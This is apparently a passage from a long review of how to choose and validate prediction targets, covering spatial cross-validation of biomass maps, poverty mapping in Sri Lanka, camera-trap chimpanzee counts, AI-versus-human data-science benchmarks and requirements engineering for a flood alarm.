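Much of the dispute comes from treating a model's accuracy as one number. Suppose a biomass model has an average error of 40 tonnes per hectare within 10 km of a training plot, 60 between 10 and 100 km, and 70 farther away. Its accuracy then depends on how far from the training plots people use it.

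| Use of the map | Squares within 10 km | Squares at 10 to 100 km | Squares beyond 100 km | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps between plots | 90% | 10% | 0% | 42 |
| Mapping a whole region | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60 |
| Mapping a new region | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70 |

If the plots are tightly clustered, random cross-validation might give an error of about 42. That figure is right for a logging company that wants to fill gaps inside its own concession. A test that removes all training plots within 100 km would give 70, which suits a government that has no plots of its own and wants to use a neighbour's model. For a country reporting the carbon in all its forests, the first figure is 18 too low and the second is 10 too high.

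Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, propose a correction. A developer runs tests at many distances and then weights the errors, L, to match the intended map:

estimated error = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

The weights add up to 1. In the example, tests within 10 km would get 20% of the total weight and those at each of the other two distances would get 40%, which gives the correct 60. The method can match environmental conditions as well as distance. In simulations it removed most of the bias, as long as the tests covered all the conditions on the map. Weighting can't help if every test was within 10 km of a plot.

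Standard cross-validation can also overestimate a map's error. It did so when Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany, because the monitoring stations were not typical of the country.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, place filling small gaps and mapping a new region at opposite ends of a continuum. They recommend splitting the data so that the distances from test squares to training squares match the distances from the map's squares to the training squares. In a new version of the Amazon experiment, this worked well for random, uneven and clustered plots. But for a new region, all the cross-validation methods gave overly optimistic estimates, partly because the region had conditions absent from the training data. The researchers therefore suggest leaving such places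 off the map. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

A developer needs to know what a map will be used for before choosing how to test it. A test designed for a different use can make a useless map look good or lead a team to discard one that would have worked.

### When measurement becomes "prediction"

All these tests compare a map with field labels, which are fairly good for biomass. Poverty is harder to measure. Many poor countries go years between household surveys, so researchers train models on satellite images and phone records to "predict poverty" in places with no recent survey. This is measurement rather than forecasting, since an official wants to know how poor a village is now. The model estimates what a particular survey would have recorded there.

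Philosophy of science has a name for this switch, "predictive reframing", and an argument against it. Researchers who set out to measure poverty have to defend their choice of measure, but if they set out to predict an index, they can take it as given and report how closely their predictions match it. The evaluation then leaves out construct validity, even though the results still go to people who want to know about poverty.

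In 2015, Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On used phone records to predict wealth in Rwanda. Their target combined answers to eight survey questions, such as whether a household had electricity, a radio or a bicycle, and how many children lived there. They published no evidence that this combination was a good measure of poverty.

Even if developers find that the model matches the index well, and economists find that the index matches poverty well, the model may not match poverty well. Its remaining errors might fall mostly on the poorest villages, and neither check would necessarily reveal this. Some apparent errors could also be improvements. If bicycles are common in one district for reasons unrelated to wealth, a satellite model that ignores them may estimate poverty more accurately than the survey index, but the difference will count as an error.

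The proposed alternative is to treat the model as a measuring instrument. People set a watch by a more accurate clock, but they use it to measure time, not to predict what the other clock would show. On this view, developers use a survey index only to calibrate the model, and they remain responsible for whether the model measures poverty. The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees the reference clock is better than the watch, whereas economists disagree about how to measure poverty. Calling a model an instrument won't settle that disagreement, but it does make the choice of index part of what has to be tested.

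### Sri Lanka's two lists of poor areas

Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, checked both links for Sri Lanka. They used phone records from two operators and satellite data, mostly from 2013, to predict an index of household assets and living conditions from the 2012 census. Sri Lanka has 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, its smallest administrative units. The researchers' random forest correctly identified 83% of the poorest quarter of these divisions, while ranking them by how dark they are at night identified 45%.

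The units belong to 331 larger areas called Divisional Secretariat Divisions (DSDs). The 83% comes from tests that held out whole DSDs. Random splits gave 87%, so the choice of test mattered far less here than for the African forests. Holding out entire provinces made a bigger difference, with the model finding 94% of the poorest quarter in Western Province but only 46% in Northern Province.

The researchers also compared the index with an official estimate of how many people in each DSD are poor, as measured by consumption. Of the 25 poorest DSDs by consumption, only 17 (68%) were among the 25 poorest by the asset index. This mismatch is separate from the model's errors. The model found 86% of the 25 poorest DSDs by the index.

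The model's share of the DSDs that are poorest by consumption could be quite different from 58%, the product of 68% and 86%. Suppose the model chooses 25 DSDs, and 22 of them are on the index's list.

- **Worst case:** the three that it misses are all among the 17 on both lists, and none of its three other choices is on the consumption list. It finds 14 of the 25, or 56%.
- **Best case:** it finds all 17, and its three other choices are on the consumption list too. It finds 20 of the 25, or 80%.

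Multiplying assumes that the model is equally good at finding the 17 and the rest of the index's list, and that none of its choices outside that list are poor by consumption. No evidence supports either assumption.

The two percentages may not refer to the same 25 places. The 86% is an average over 1,000 tests, each holding out a fifth of the DSDs, or about 66. Algama and colleagues define their score by ranking only the places under test, so "the 25 poorest" seems to mean 25 out of 66, not 25 out of 331. Choosing 25 of 66 at random would find 38% of the 25 poorest on average.

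The obvious solution is to compare the model's choices directly with the consumption figures for the same DSDs, which the researchers recommend but don't report. Even that would not compare the choices with actual consumption, because the figures are estimates that combine a household survey with the same census.

The 86% may also be too high, because the study's records don't show whether the network that processed the satellite images had already learned from the held-out labels. And all 1,925 units that the training data labelled as poor were rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban areas to learn from, even though Sri Lanka has poor people in its cities.

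### Accurate for a country, uncertain for a village

The wealth gap between urban and rural areas can make a poverty map look more accurate than it is. Suppose half of a country's areas are urban, with an average wealth of 60, half are rural, with an average of 40, and the standard deviation within each half is 10. A model that uses only whether an area is urban or rural has an R² of 0.5, because the gap between the two averages accounts for half the total variance (100 out of 200). But the model predicts the same wealth for every rural area, so it can't help anyone choose between two villages.

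Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, found signs of this in ten countries. Their models had R² values between 0.47 and 0.70, and the correlation between predicted and actual wealth ranks was 0.71 to 0.83. In every country, that correlation was clearly lower among urban areas, rural areas or both. It fell as low as 0.40 among rural areas in one country. (They split their data at random, on the grounds that such maps usually fill gaps in countries that already have surveys.)

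In simulated aid programmes for the poorest fifth of areas, the errors affected who got help. Where poverty was mostly rural, the models tended to overestimate the wealth ranking of rural areas, so those areas received too little aid. The models also tended to miss some poor people in cities where many of the poor were urban. Adjusting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas helped in some cases but required reliable data on which areas were urban.

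Estimates for individual places can be very uncertain even when R² is high. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, used satellite images to estimate household assets, on a scale from 0 to 100, in about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their R² of 0.75 is close to the best reported. They checked the model's 90% prediction intervals on neighbourhoods left out of training and widened them until they contained the true value for 90% of those neighbourhoods. The median interval was 28.7 points wide. An interval of that width around the average neighbourhood would run from about 18 to 47, or from households with few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

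If an aid programme set its limit at 20 points and relied on the model's best guesses, it would wrongly exclude 20% of eligible neighbourhoods and include 13% of ineligible ones. Pettersson and colleagues suggest using the intervals to decide where to send surveyors. Neighbourhoods whose intervals are entirely below the limit get aid immediately, those whose intervals are entirely above it get none, and surveyors visit the rest. The programme can set a maximum share of eligible neighbourhoods to exclude, and the method stays within that maximum on average if the new neighbourhoods resemble the ones used for checking. In simulations, this method delivered substantially more aid per eligible recipient than the alternatives.

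This is a good example of designing for decision value, since the same uncertain model becomes useful once somebody plans around its errors. But the guarantee applies only to the asset index, so it doesn't protect a family that owns a television but can't afford enough food.

### Counting chimpanzees

Ecologists often count animals with camera traps, which record video when something moves. The cameras miss some animals, especially distant ones. Camera trap distance sampling corrects for this by fitting a curve to show how the chance of detection falls with distance. If the cameras detect about half the animals in front of them, the ecologist roughly doubles the count.

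Chimpanzees can bias the population estimate by reacting to cameras. A chimpanzee that stops to stare stays in view longer, which raises the estimate, while one that avoids the camera lowers it. Experts therefore watch the videos and remove the clips that show a reaction, which takes a lot of time.

Chan, Brookes and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models*, trained a classifier to do this instead. It had a mean average precision of 87.82%, which most developers would consider a strong result. Average precision was 95.31% for clips without a reaction but only 73.95% for clips with one, and those are the clips that need removing. (The simple average of these two numbers is 84.63%, so the headline figure appears to give more weight to the commoner kind of clip.)

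The team then ran the classifier on 413 videos from Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated the number of chimpanzees using two common detection curves.

| Clips removed | Estimate with hazard-rate curve (95% interval) | Estimate with half-normal curve (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,575 (1,122 to 4,981) | 2,529 (1,313 to 4,332) |
| By an expert | 1,680 (578 to 3,235) | 1,954 (693 to 4,015) |
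| By the classifier | 2,029 (703 to 3,658) | 2,235 (745 to 3,806) |

The estimates were 21% and 14% higher with the classifier than with the expert. In each case, the classifier made more than half of the correction that the expert made, but its estimate could still lead a park manager to believe in several hundred chimpanzees that may not exist. The same classifications led to a different size of error with each curve. Chan and colleagues conclude that it matters which clips a classifier gets wrong as well as how many.

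The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The intervals are very wide and overlap almost entirely. The difference could still be real, because both estimates come from the same videos and share most of their uncertainty, but the study doesn't report an interval for the difference itself. Using a different curve changed the expert's estimate by 16%, about as much as replacing the expert with the classifier. The density estimates differ by only about 6%, which is puzzling because density and total should rise in proportion in a park of fixed size. The true number of chimpanzees is unknown, so the study can only measure disagreement with an expert, who may also have misjudged some clips.

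A mediocre score can also be good enough. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Whytock and colleagues in which a classifier for 26 central African mammals and birds identified the right species only 78% of the time. Its labels still led to the same conclusions as expert labels about how many species were present, where they lived and when they were active. Presumably many of its mistakes cancelled out or did not affect those results. An ecologist could not have known from either classifier's score whether to trust it.

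### Where a pigeon is looking

Chan and colleagues' second case has a better reference, because a motion-capture dataset provides the true positions of points on pigeons' heads. Biologists need the angle of a pigeon's head to work out what it is looking at, but developers usually judge tracking models by the distance in millimetres between each predicted point and its true position.

| Model | Median position error | Median angle error | Root mean squared angle error |
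|---|---|---|---|
| LToHP | 4.12 mm | 3.61° | 9.3° |
| 3D-ViTPose | 5.09 mm | 4.17° | 15.7° |
| 3D-DLC | 5.28 mm | 3.34° | 13.8° |
| 3D-KP-RCNN | 5.46 mm | 4.23° | 18.2° |

LToHP was best at finding the points, but 3D-DLC had the smallest median error in the angle. This can happen because the angle depends on the direction of the position errors as well as their size. If two points on the head are 20 mm apart and a model places both 1 mm too far forward, the angle doesn't change. If it places one 1 mm too far forward and the other 1 mm too far back, the position errors are the same size, but the head seems to have turned by almost 6°.

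The best model depends on what the biologist needs. LToHP had the lowest root mean squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, so it may suit a study that a few large errors would spoil. But all four models had a median error below 5°, which the researchers considered acceptable, so a biologist could reasonably pick the fastest.

### Choosing a model by its ImageNet score

Before training a classifier for chimpanzees or plankton, a team usually picks a general image model to build on. Many teams choose one by its score on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tests whether that score predicts performance on nine ecological tasks, such as identifying individual beluga whales, naming species in camera-trap pictures and recognising animal behaviour in drone footage. Most tasks use a score that counts rare classes as much as common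 ones.

Across 46 models, ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in BioBench scores. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both scored 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 averaged 41.7 on BioBench and AIMv2 averaged 36.9. BioCLIP 2 also averaged 41.7, although it scored only 80.0% on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy was still of some use, since SigLIP 2 scored highest on both benchmarks among the leading models that Stevens lists from each family.

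Stevens also reports that among models above 75% on ImageNet, the one with the higher ImageNet score is worse on BioBench about 30% of the time. He calculated this figure from the formula ½(1 − ρ), where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation (here 0.42), rather than by counting pairs of models. The formula is exact for Kendall's tau, not Spearman's ρ. If the scores followed bell curves, a ρ of 0.42 would mean that the model with the higher ImageNet score is worse on BioBench in about 36% of pairs. The correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.65, and leaving out weaker models would tend to lower it because the remaining scores are closer together.

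For these results, Stevens kept each model's main parameters fixed and trained a simple classifier on top, so retraining the whole model might change the ranking. BioBench also scores labels rather than the conclusions ecologists draw from them, so a model could do well on the benchmark's camera-trap task and still give a biased count of chimpanzees. To detect that bias, a team would have to calculate the full population estimate from the model's labels, as Chan and colleagues did, or perhaps use a metric learned from ecologists' judgements.

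## Whether both domain and AI expertise are needed

People found several of the faults described so far because they knew something that was not in the data. Doctors could explain why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients. Bracher and Funk knew that late reports change hospital admission counts. Cases like these suggest an argument that specifying a prediction task takes knowledge of both the field and machine learning:

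1. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether a target is relevant to the goal. That takes knowledge of the field.
2. Without statistical training, it is hard to tell whether a target is feasible, whether future information has leaked into the inputs, or whether the way cases entered the data has distorted it.
3. People with only one kind of knowledge miss faults that people with the other kind would see.
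4. Any of these faults can make a model useless.
5. A good specification therefore needs both kinds of knowledge.

The conclusion is about knowledge rather than job titles, so one person or one computer program could have both kinds. "Needs" is also a little strong, because a team with no epidemiologist might copy a good target from somebody else or pick one by luck. It is more convincing to argue that a team lacking either kind of knowledge is more likely to make a serious mistake and less likely to notice it.

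### What people who know the field can see

The safest claim in the argument is that data alone cannot establish relevance, because the intended outcome is missing from the data. But this doesn't mean that only a specialist can judge relevance. Anyone can see that the number of hospitals in Wales next week is a useless thing to predict, and a simple text-similarity program roughly matched student judges on survey questions.

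Other cases take more knowledge. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues, 2021) describes two years of projects in which a Microsoft lab built models for outside organisations. In one, the lab predicted the late effects of chemotherapy and got better results than earlier work by including every drug as an input. But clinical researchers knew that previous studies had linked only certain drugs to certain late effects, so the lab concluded that the other drugs were probably spurious predictors and should be left out.

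The clinicians' objection isn't conclusive. A drug that causes no late effects can still improve a forecast if doctors mostly give it to sicker patients, and earlier studies may have missed a real link. Testing the model at a hospital with different prescribing habits would help settle the question. But a data scientist who saw only the improved score would have had no reason to run that test.

Domain knowledge also determines which errors matter. Kshirsagar and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies fish from underwater cameras. It may be highly accurate for a few common species, but that accuracy is of little use if officials will decide whether to allow a development project by checking for a rare species.

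### What statistical training adds

People who know a field well may not know what a model can do with their data. One partner organisation asked the Microsoft lab for a model that could extract an author's subtle intentions from one or two sentences, using a small collection of unlabelled documents. The lab persuaded the partner to classify the texts by topic instead, and helped label them. The partner could then use text for the first time in its work on how human activity affects environmental resources.

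Statistical training should also help people notice leakage, where a model has information in training or testing that it will not have in use. Kshirsagar and colleagues criticise studies of wildfire risk for splitting their records at random, which can make a model look more accurate than it is, for the same reason as with the clustered forest plots. They also report that until shortly before 2021, every study that classified animals in camera-trap pictures had allowed the same camera locations in both training and testing. Those studies reported precision and recall above 90%. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The models performed much worse at new locations and worse still in new ecosystems.

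These examples are awkward for the argument, because many of the people who made the mistakes presumably had training in machine learning. They overlooked the fact that ecologists keep putting cameras in new places. An ecologist would know this but might not know that a random split hides the problem, so somebody has to put the two facts together. A hospital that lets its doctors choose a target and then hands the testing over to data scientists has both kinds of knowledge but could still miss a fault like this one.

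### What happens when the two groups work together

*Making the Right Thing* (2025) reports that data science teams often think of products that customers don't want, while design teams think of products that nobody can build. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, an account of design workshops on intensive care, describes the same contrast between data scientists and domain experts. Both papers treat this as a known problem but do not measure how common it is.

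Mao, Wang and colleagues interviewed 22 people from biomedical projects for *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations* (2019). One team wanted to plan treatment resources for sepsis patients, and its data scientists turned this goal into predicting how long patients would live. While they were defining mortality and handling missing data, their biomedical colleagues began asking about different types and stages of the disease. One data scientist said they "were lost in which model to build."

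Mao and colleagues call data scientists "prone-to-predict" because a prediction problem has a well-defined outcome, mature algorithms and a mathematical loss function, and because the field rewards people for beating earlier models. A biomedical scientist on another team cared more about which interventions were possible than about accurate predictions, and so wanted an answer to a what-if question. The scientist found the translation into a data science problem hard to follow and wondered what the alternatives were. Data scientists often didn't know enough about medical practice and clinical trials to make sense of the records.

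The interviews support the claim that each group misses things the other can see. But having both groups is not enough, since the sepsis team had both and still got stuck. Mao and colleagues don't think every such breakdown is bad. Several teams ended up with a better question than the one they began with, and the researchers argue that scientific discovery can benefit when a team agrees on how to work but keeps questioning what it is working on. Teams with a deadline, such as a hospital that needs an alarm before winter, have less time to revise their question.

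Neither the interviews nor the Microsoft lab's account can show that domain and AI expertise are both necessary, because almost everyone involved worked in a mixed collaboration. A better test would randomly assign goals to domain experts, data scientists or mixed teams, then compare how useful their specifications were.

### The AgentDS competition

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent comparison relevant to this question. AgentDS was designed to compare AI systems with people who use AI, on 17 challenges in commerce, food production, health care, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. In October 2025, 29 teams, with 80 people in total, competed for ten days. They could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 entries per challenge.

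The researchers later ran two kinds of AI-only entry. In one, a language model wrote a complete program from a single prompt. In the other, an agent could run its code, look at the results and revise its approach for up to ten minutes per challenge. All three agents used Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers ranked each AI entry separately against the 29 teams, so several have the same rank.

| Entry | Type | Overall score | Rank |
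|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | People using AI | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind | Agent | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Agent | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single prompt | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single prompt | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI | Agent | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single prompt | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single prompt | 0.216 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | People using AI | 0.156 | – |

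The AI systems mostly used standard methods and made poor use of the images, documents and other files that came with the main tables. People contributed knowledge of the field. In the health care challenges, for instance, several participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges. Some also chose models with slightly lower validation scores because they suspected the top-scoring ones had overfitted.

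The ranks depend on how many challenges a team entered as well as how well it did in them. A team that finished in place r out of n in a challenge scored (n + 1 − r)/n, and a team that skipped the challenge scored zero. If every team had entered every challenge, the average score would have been just over 0.5. The median was 0.156, so many teams must have skipped a lot of challenges, and beating the median team is weak evidence of an AI system's skill. MorphMind's score is roughly what an average entrant would get by entering all 17.

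The AI systems had newer models than the participants, but only ten minutes per challenge compared with the participants' ten days. Luo and colleagues also designed the challenges so that generic methods would do badly. They hid some of the information that determined the answer in images and other files, and checked that a standard program using only the table fell short. The result is good evidence that these AI systems failed to find the hidden information, but it can't show how often real tasks depend on information outside the table.

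Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone. They did not test people without AI, so the competition supports only the claim that people with AI do better than AI alone. More importantly for the argument about specification, the organisers had already chosen every target and metric, so no team had to decide what to predict. The teams did show that domain knowledge can help in constructing inputs and choosing between models.

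### When expert judgement is reliable

The argument also assumes that domain experts are right about their fields. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on when this is likely. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that expert intuition is valid if the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. James Shanteau added that experts do best on problems they can break into parts and check against a clear standard. Philip Tetlock found that expertise tends to fail in long-range political forecasting, which meets few of these conditions. Paul Meehl and later researchers showed that simple rules often outperform clinicians' unstructured judgement.

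Domain experts often get poor feedback on whether a proxy is good, which is the judgement that the argument for involving them relies on most. A charge nurse who predicts at noon how crowded the emergency department will be at four o'clock learns the answer that afternoon, and could become very good at this over several years. But an expert who judges whether a head count is a good proxy for danger to patients may never learn whether they were right, because no record contains the intended outcome.

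This may help explain why primary care doctors did so little to correct the algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. They knew a lot about illness, but they probably saw little evidence of how the patients they passed over would have done with extra help.

Domain experts are likely to be more reliable about the facts behind a judgement of relevance than about the judgement itself. Hospital staff, for example, see every week how a ward records admissions, what nurses do when an alarm sounds, and which patients miss appointments. A team will probably learn more by asking experts about these facts than by asking whether a target "seems right".

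### Data competitions won by outsiders

Some of the best evidence against the need for domain expertise is that outsiders have beaten a field's specialists in public competitions. PRO-ACT is a database of clinical trial and patient records on ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Its first public competition, in 2012, attracted 1,073 entrants from 64 countries. Mao and colleagues report that the winning algorithms from PRO-ACT's competitions outperformed the organisers' own methods and ALS clinicians' predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold similarly won CASP, a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins.

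These victories show that outsiders can be excellent at finding f, the function that predicts the target, but not that they could have chosen the target. For large biomedical competitions, a panel of organisers, biomedical scientists and data scientists often sets the question, so both kinds of expertise shape the specification before outsiders see it. Planning can take months, and one organiser described trial runs in which one or two people tested a few algorithms to give entrants a baseline.

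Entrants may also be unable to tell when the organisers have made a mistake. Kshirsagar and colleagues describe a dataset for predicting pregnancy outcomes in India on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions. The dataset lacked key data from the original survey, which made the predictions misleading. Ranking entrants on one metric also gives them little reason to question the task. A biomedical scientist who organised competitions told Mao and colleagues that everyone copied the best solution and adjusted it slightly.

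Competitions limit this argument, however. If a field has a target close to its intended outcome, as CASP does with measured protein shapes, people with little domain knowledge may be able to do most of the remaining work.

### People who have both kinds of knowledge

Many epidemiologists have extensive statistical training, and some data scientists have worked in hospitals for years. A mixed team isn't always necessary, because one person can have both kinds of knowledge. Such people may even be better at spotting faults like the camera-trap splits, because they can put the two facts together without having to know which question to ask a colleague.

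People with broad training still have gaps in their knowledge. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed all knew something about health care or education, but the one who gave up on the coeliac disease model learned only later that biostatisticians had methods for such data. Someone can also know epidemiology and statistics well without knowing that a particular hospital enters its weekend admissions on Monday.

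### What AI systems can supply

AI systems may now have enough knowledge to replace one or both of the experts. The case is stronger for replacing the AI expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research, using eight tasks such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent carried it out. The study recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

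Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as these best attempts to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The models still had a statistical weakness. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human runs first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

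Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the goal and a way to measure progress in advance. Each model received instructions and validation data, and could get a validation score for every submission. They did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving.

On four of the tasks, the models received neither the validation data nor the scoring function, and were told only that a hidden score existed. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 relative to the human experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Opus 5.0 usually responded by building its own test, often from public data selected as likely to resemble the hidden data. Building a test is part of what a person does when choosing a metric, though someone else had still set the goal.

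Models also seem to know a lot about other fields but do not always use that knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. These were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an equally good but different choice could lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had not applied. But giving the right hint requires knowing what matters in that case, which is much of what a team wants from a domain expert.

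The AgentDS results fit this pattern. Medical textbooks list normal ranges for vital signs, so the AI systems probably had this information but may have failed to identify it as useful.

A test in political science separates choosing a question from designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which were which. The graders preferred the designs of almost all the new models from January 2026 onwards to Snyder's. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which outside events create comparable groups, a skill that helps people deal with selection effects.

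The graders mostly thought that the models' questions were less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to be rated higher. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found more agreement about proposals for AI safety research, after letting researchers discuss their differences and keeping only judgements they felt strongly about. It estimates that human researchers would match the preferred answer for 77% of pairs. Claude Fable 5 matched it for 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

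*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by AI agents with what scientists went on to publish, and found that the agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. It is therefore too early to conclude that models are good at methods and bad at questions. However, a good idea that nobody else had would score badly on this measure. The measure also differs from Hall and Myers's, so the two results may not conflict.

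AI can help people without replacing them. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) compared teams with and without AI assistance, a comparison AgentDS could not make. The assisted teams listed more possible impacts of AI systems, of equal or better quality. The benefit seemed greatest when a team knew enough to put the AI's suggestions in context and build on them.

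These studies weaken the case for always involving a human data scientist. They give less support for leaving out domain experts such as a hospital's nurses, who know things about the hospital that nobody has written down. Nurses could tell a model some of this, but they would then be supplying the domain expertise.

### Who has the authority to set the goal

A hospital can give places in a care programme to its sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. How sick patients are and how much they would benefit are factual questions that an AI system might one day answer better than any doctor. But which group should come first is a question of values, and more medical knowledge doesn't settle it.

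In the argument for two kinds of expertise, the phrase "relevance to the goal" conflates a question of fact with a decision. Whether spending tracks illness is a factual question, but someone with authority has to decide whether the programme exists to treat illness or to save money. A hospital board has that authority because other people have given it the job and can hold it to account. Knowledge does not give an AI system or a cardiologist the same authority. The board could still adopt a goal drafted by a model or a consultant, provided its members understood it well enough to say no.

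The right way to handle a disagreement between experts depends on its cause. If two nurses disagree about whether 75 minutes is enough time to respond to an alarm, a team can time some responses, but more data may not help two doctors who disagree about whether lung cancer screening should find the most cancers or add the most years of life. Goldfarb and colleagues, who work for a company that builds automated judges from expert standards, first check whether a disagreement comes from an unclear definition. If reasonable experts still differ, they ask a larger group and, as a last resort, take a majority vote.

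A vote produces a usable label but hides how divided the experts were. If five of nine doctors prefer adding years of life, the dataset looks the same as if all nine did. And when the dispute is about values, it isn't obvious why only doctors should vote.

The Microsoft lab lets its partner organisations define what counts as a good result. This is sensible for a technical team that knows little about conservation or public health, but a partner organisation is not the same as the people its work affects. Kshirsagar and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that such projects can take a paternalistic view of communities.

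The people affected often have facts that neither the domain expert nor the AI expert has. Patients who rarely see a doctor know whether the bus timetable, the cost of a day off work or a bad experience at the clinic keeps them away, and each reason would distort a spending record differently. Even when they are not well informed, the people affected have a claim to be heard, because a defendant in Cook County has to wear the electronic monitor and a pupil in Wisconsin has to live with being labelled high risk.

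Such claims can conflict, and not everyone can have a veto. A defendant can't choose the court's risk threshold, and victims of past crimes might want a different threshold than the defendant does. But before anyone trains a model, officials can ask both groups which mistakes they fear most. They can then explain publicly why they chose the threshold.

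## Methods for choosing and checking a target

Once someone with authority has set a goal, a team still has to find a target that serves it. Several methods can help, mostly by making the team write down its unstated assumptions. Some have exposed real faults, but researchers have rarely tested whether teams that use them choose better targets.

### Requirements engineering and a flood alarm

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguished three things in 1997:

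- **Requirement (R):** what people want to be true in the world.
- **Specification (S):** what the machine must do.
- **Domain assumptions (D):** facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does.

The assumptions and the specification must together guarantee the requirement, which engineers write as D, S ⊨ R.

Suppose a town wants residents to have time to leave before water enters their homes. A team trains a model to predict, six hours ahead, whether the river will pass 3 metres at a gauge. If the model predicts that it will, an alarm system texts every household. This meets the town's goal only if no home floods unless the river passes 3 metres, people read the texts, and six hours is enough time to leave.

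One night a storm overwhelms the drains and floods 200 homes while the river stays at 2 metres. The model correctly predicts a low river, so nobody gets a text. The system meets its specification, but the requirement is not met because the team wrongly assumed that homes flood only when the river is high. The team could change the specification and predict water in the streets, which would take data on rainfall and drains. It could narrow the requirement and tell residents that the alarm covers only river floods. Or the town could build bigger drains to make the assumption true.

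A resident who remembers the last big storm might spot the bad assumption at once, but only if somebody has written it down. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL that looks for such assumptions by searching for failures. Their example is a car that brakes automatically. The overall goal is that pedestrians cross safely. The team refines it into smaller goals for each part of the system, so the camera software must detect pedestrians and the controller must brake. Both depend on the assumption that pedestrians are visible. An obstacle is any condition that prevents a goal, such as fog. The process then has four steps:

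1. Generate varied scenarios, run them in a simulator and look for violations of the requirement.
2. Discard failures in conditions that the system was never meant to handle.
3. Group the remaining failures into obstacles.
4. Change the data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement, and test again.

In the simulator, the original software consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The team recorded small pedestrians as an obstacle and retrained the software on 1,000 labelled examples of children. In normal weather, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to zero. Another repair, which needed no retraining, made the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. With this repair, the car hit a child in 2 of 25 runs.

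These results are better evidence for the repairs than for REAL, because no real stakeholders took part and the researchers did not compare REAL with another process. Their explanation for late braking with a larger detector, 1.6 milliseconds of extra processing, also looks doubtful, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers only about 2 cm in that time. The search is also limited to the kinds of scenario that someone has specified for the generator. If the flood team varied only the height of the river, the search would miss the role of the drains.

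### Tracing a prediction to an outcome

Programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work, has a simpler tool. A programme logic diagram connects an organisation's resources to its activities, and its activities to short-term and long-term outcomes. Liu and colleagues recommend it for predictive models, where the chain might be:

staff and records → prediction → decision → action → outcome

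For each arrow, a team can write down who does what and why the next step should follow. An arrow that nobody can explain is a fault that an accuracy score would not reveal.

*Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) recounts the history of two hospital alarms for severe sepsis that had this fault. The first mostly identified patients whom staff were already monitoring or treating. Its developers then built an alarm that predicted sepsis earlier, but doctors changed care even less often in response. The patients still seemed stable when the alert came, and staff had no agreed action to take.

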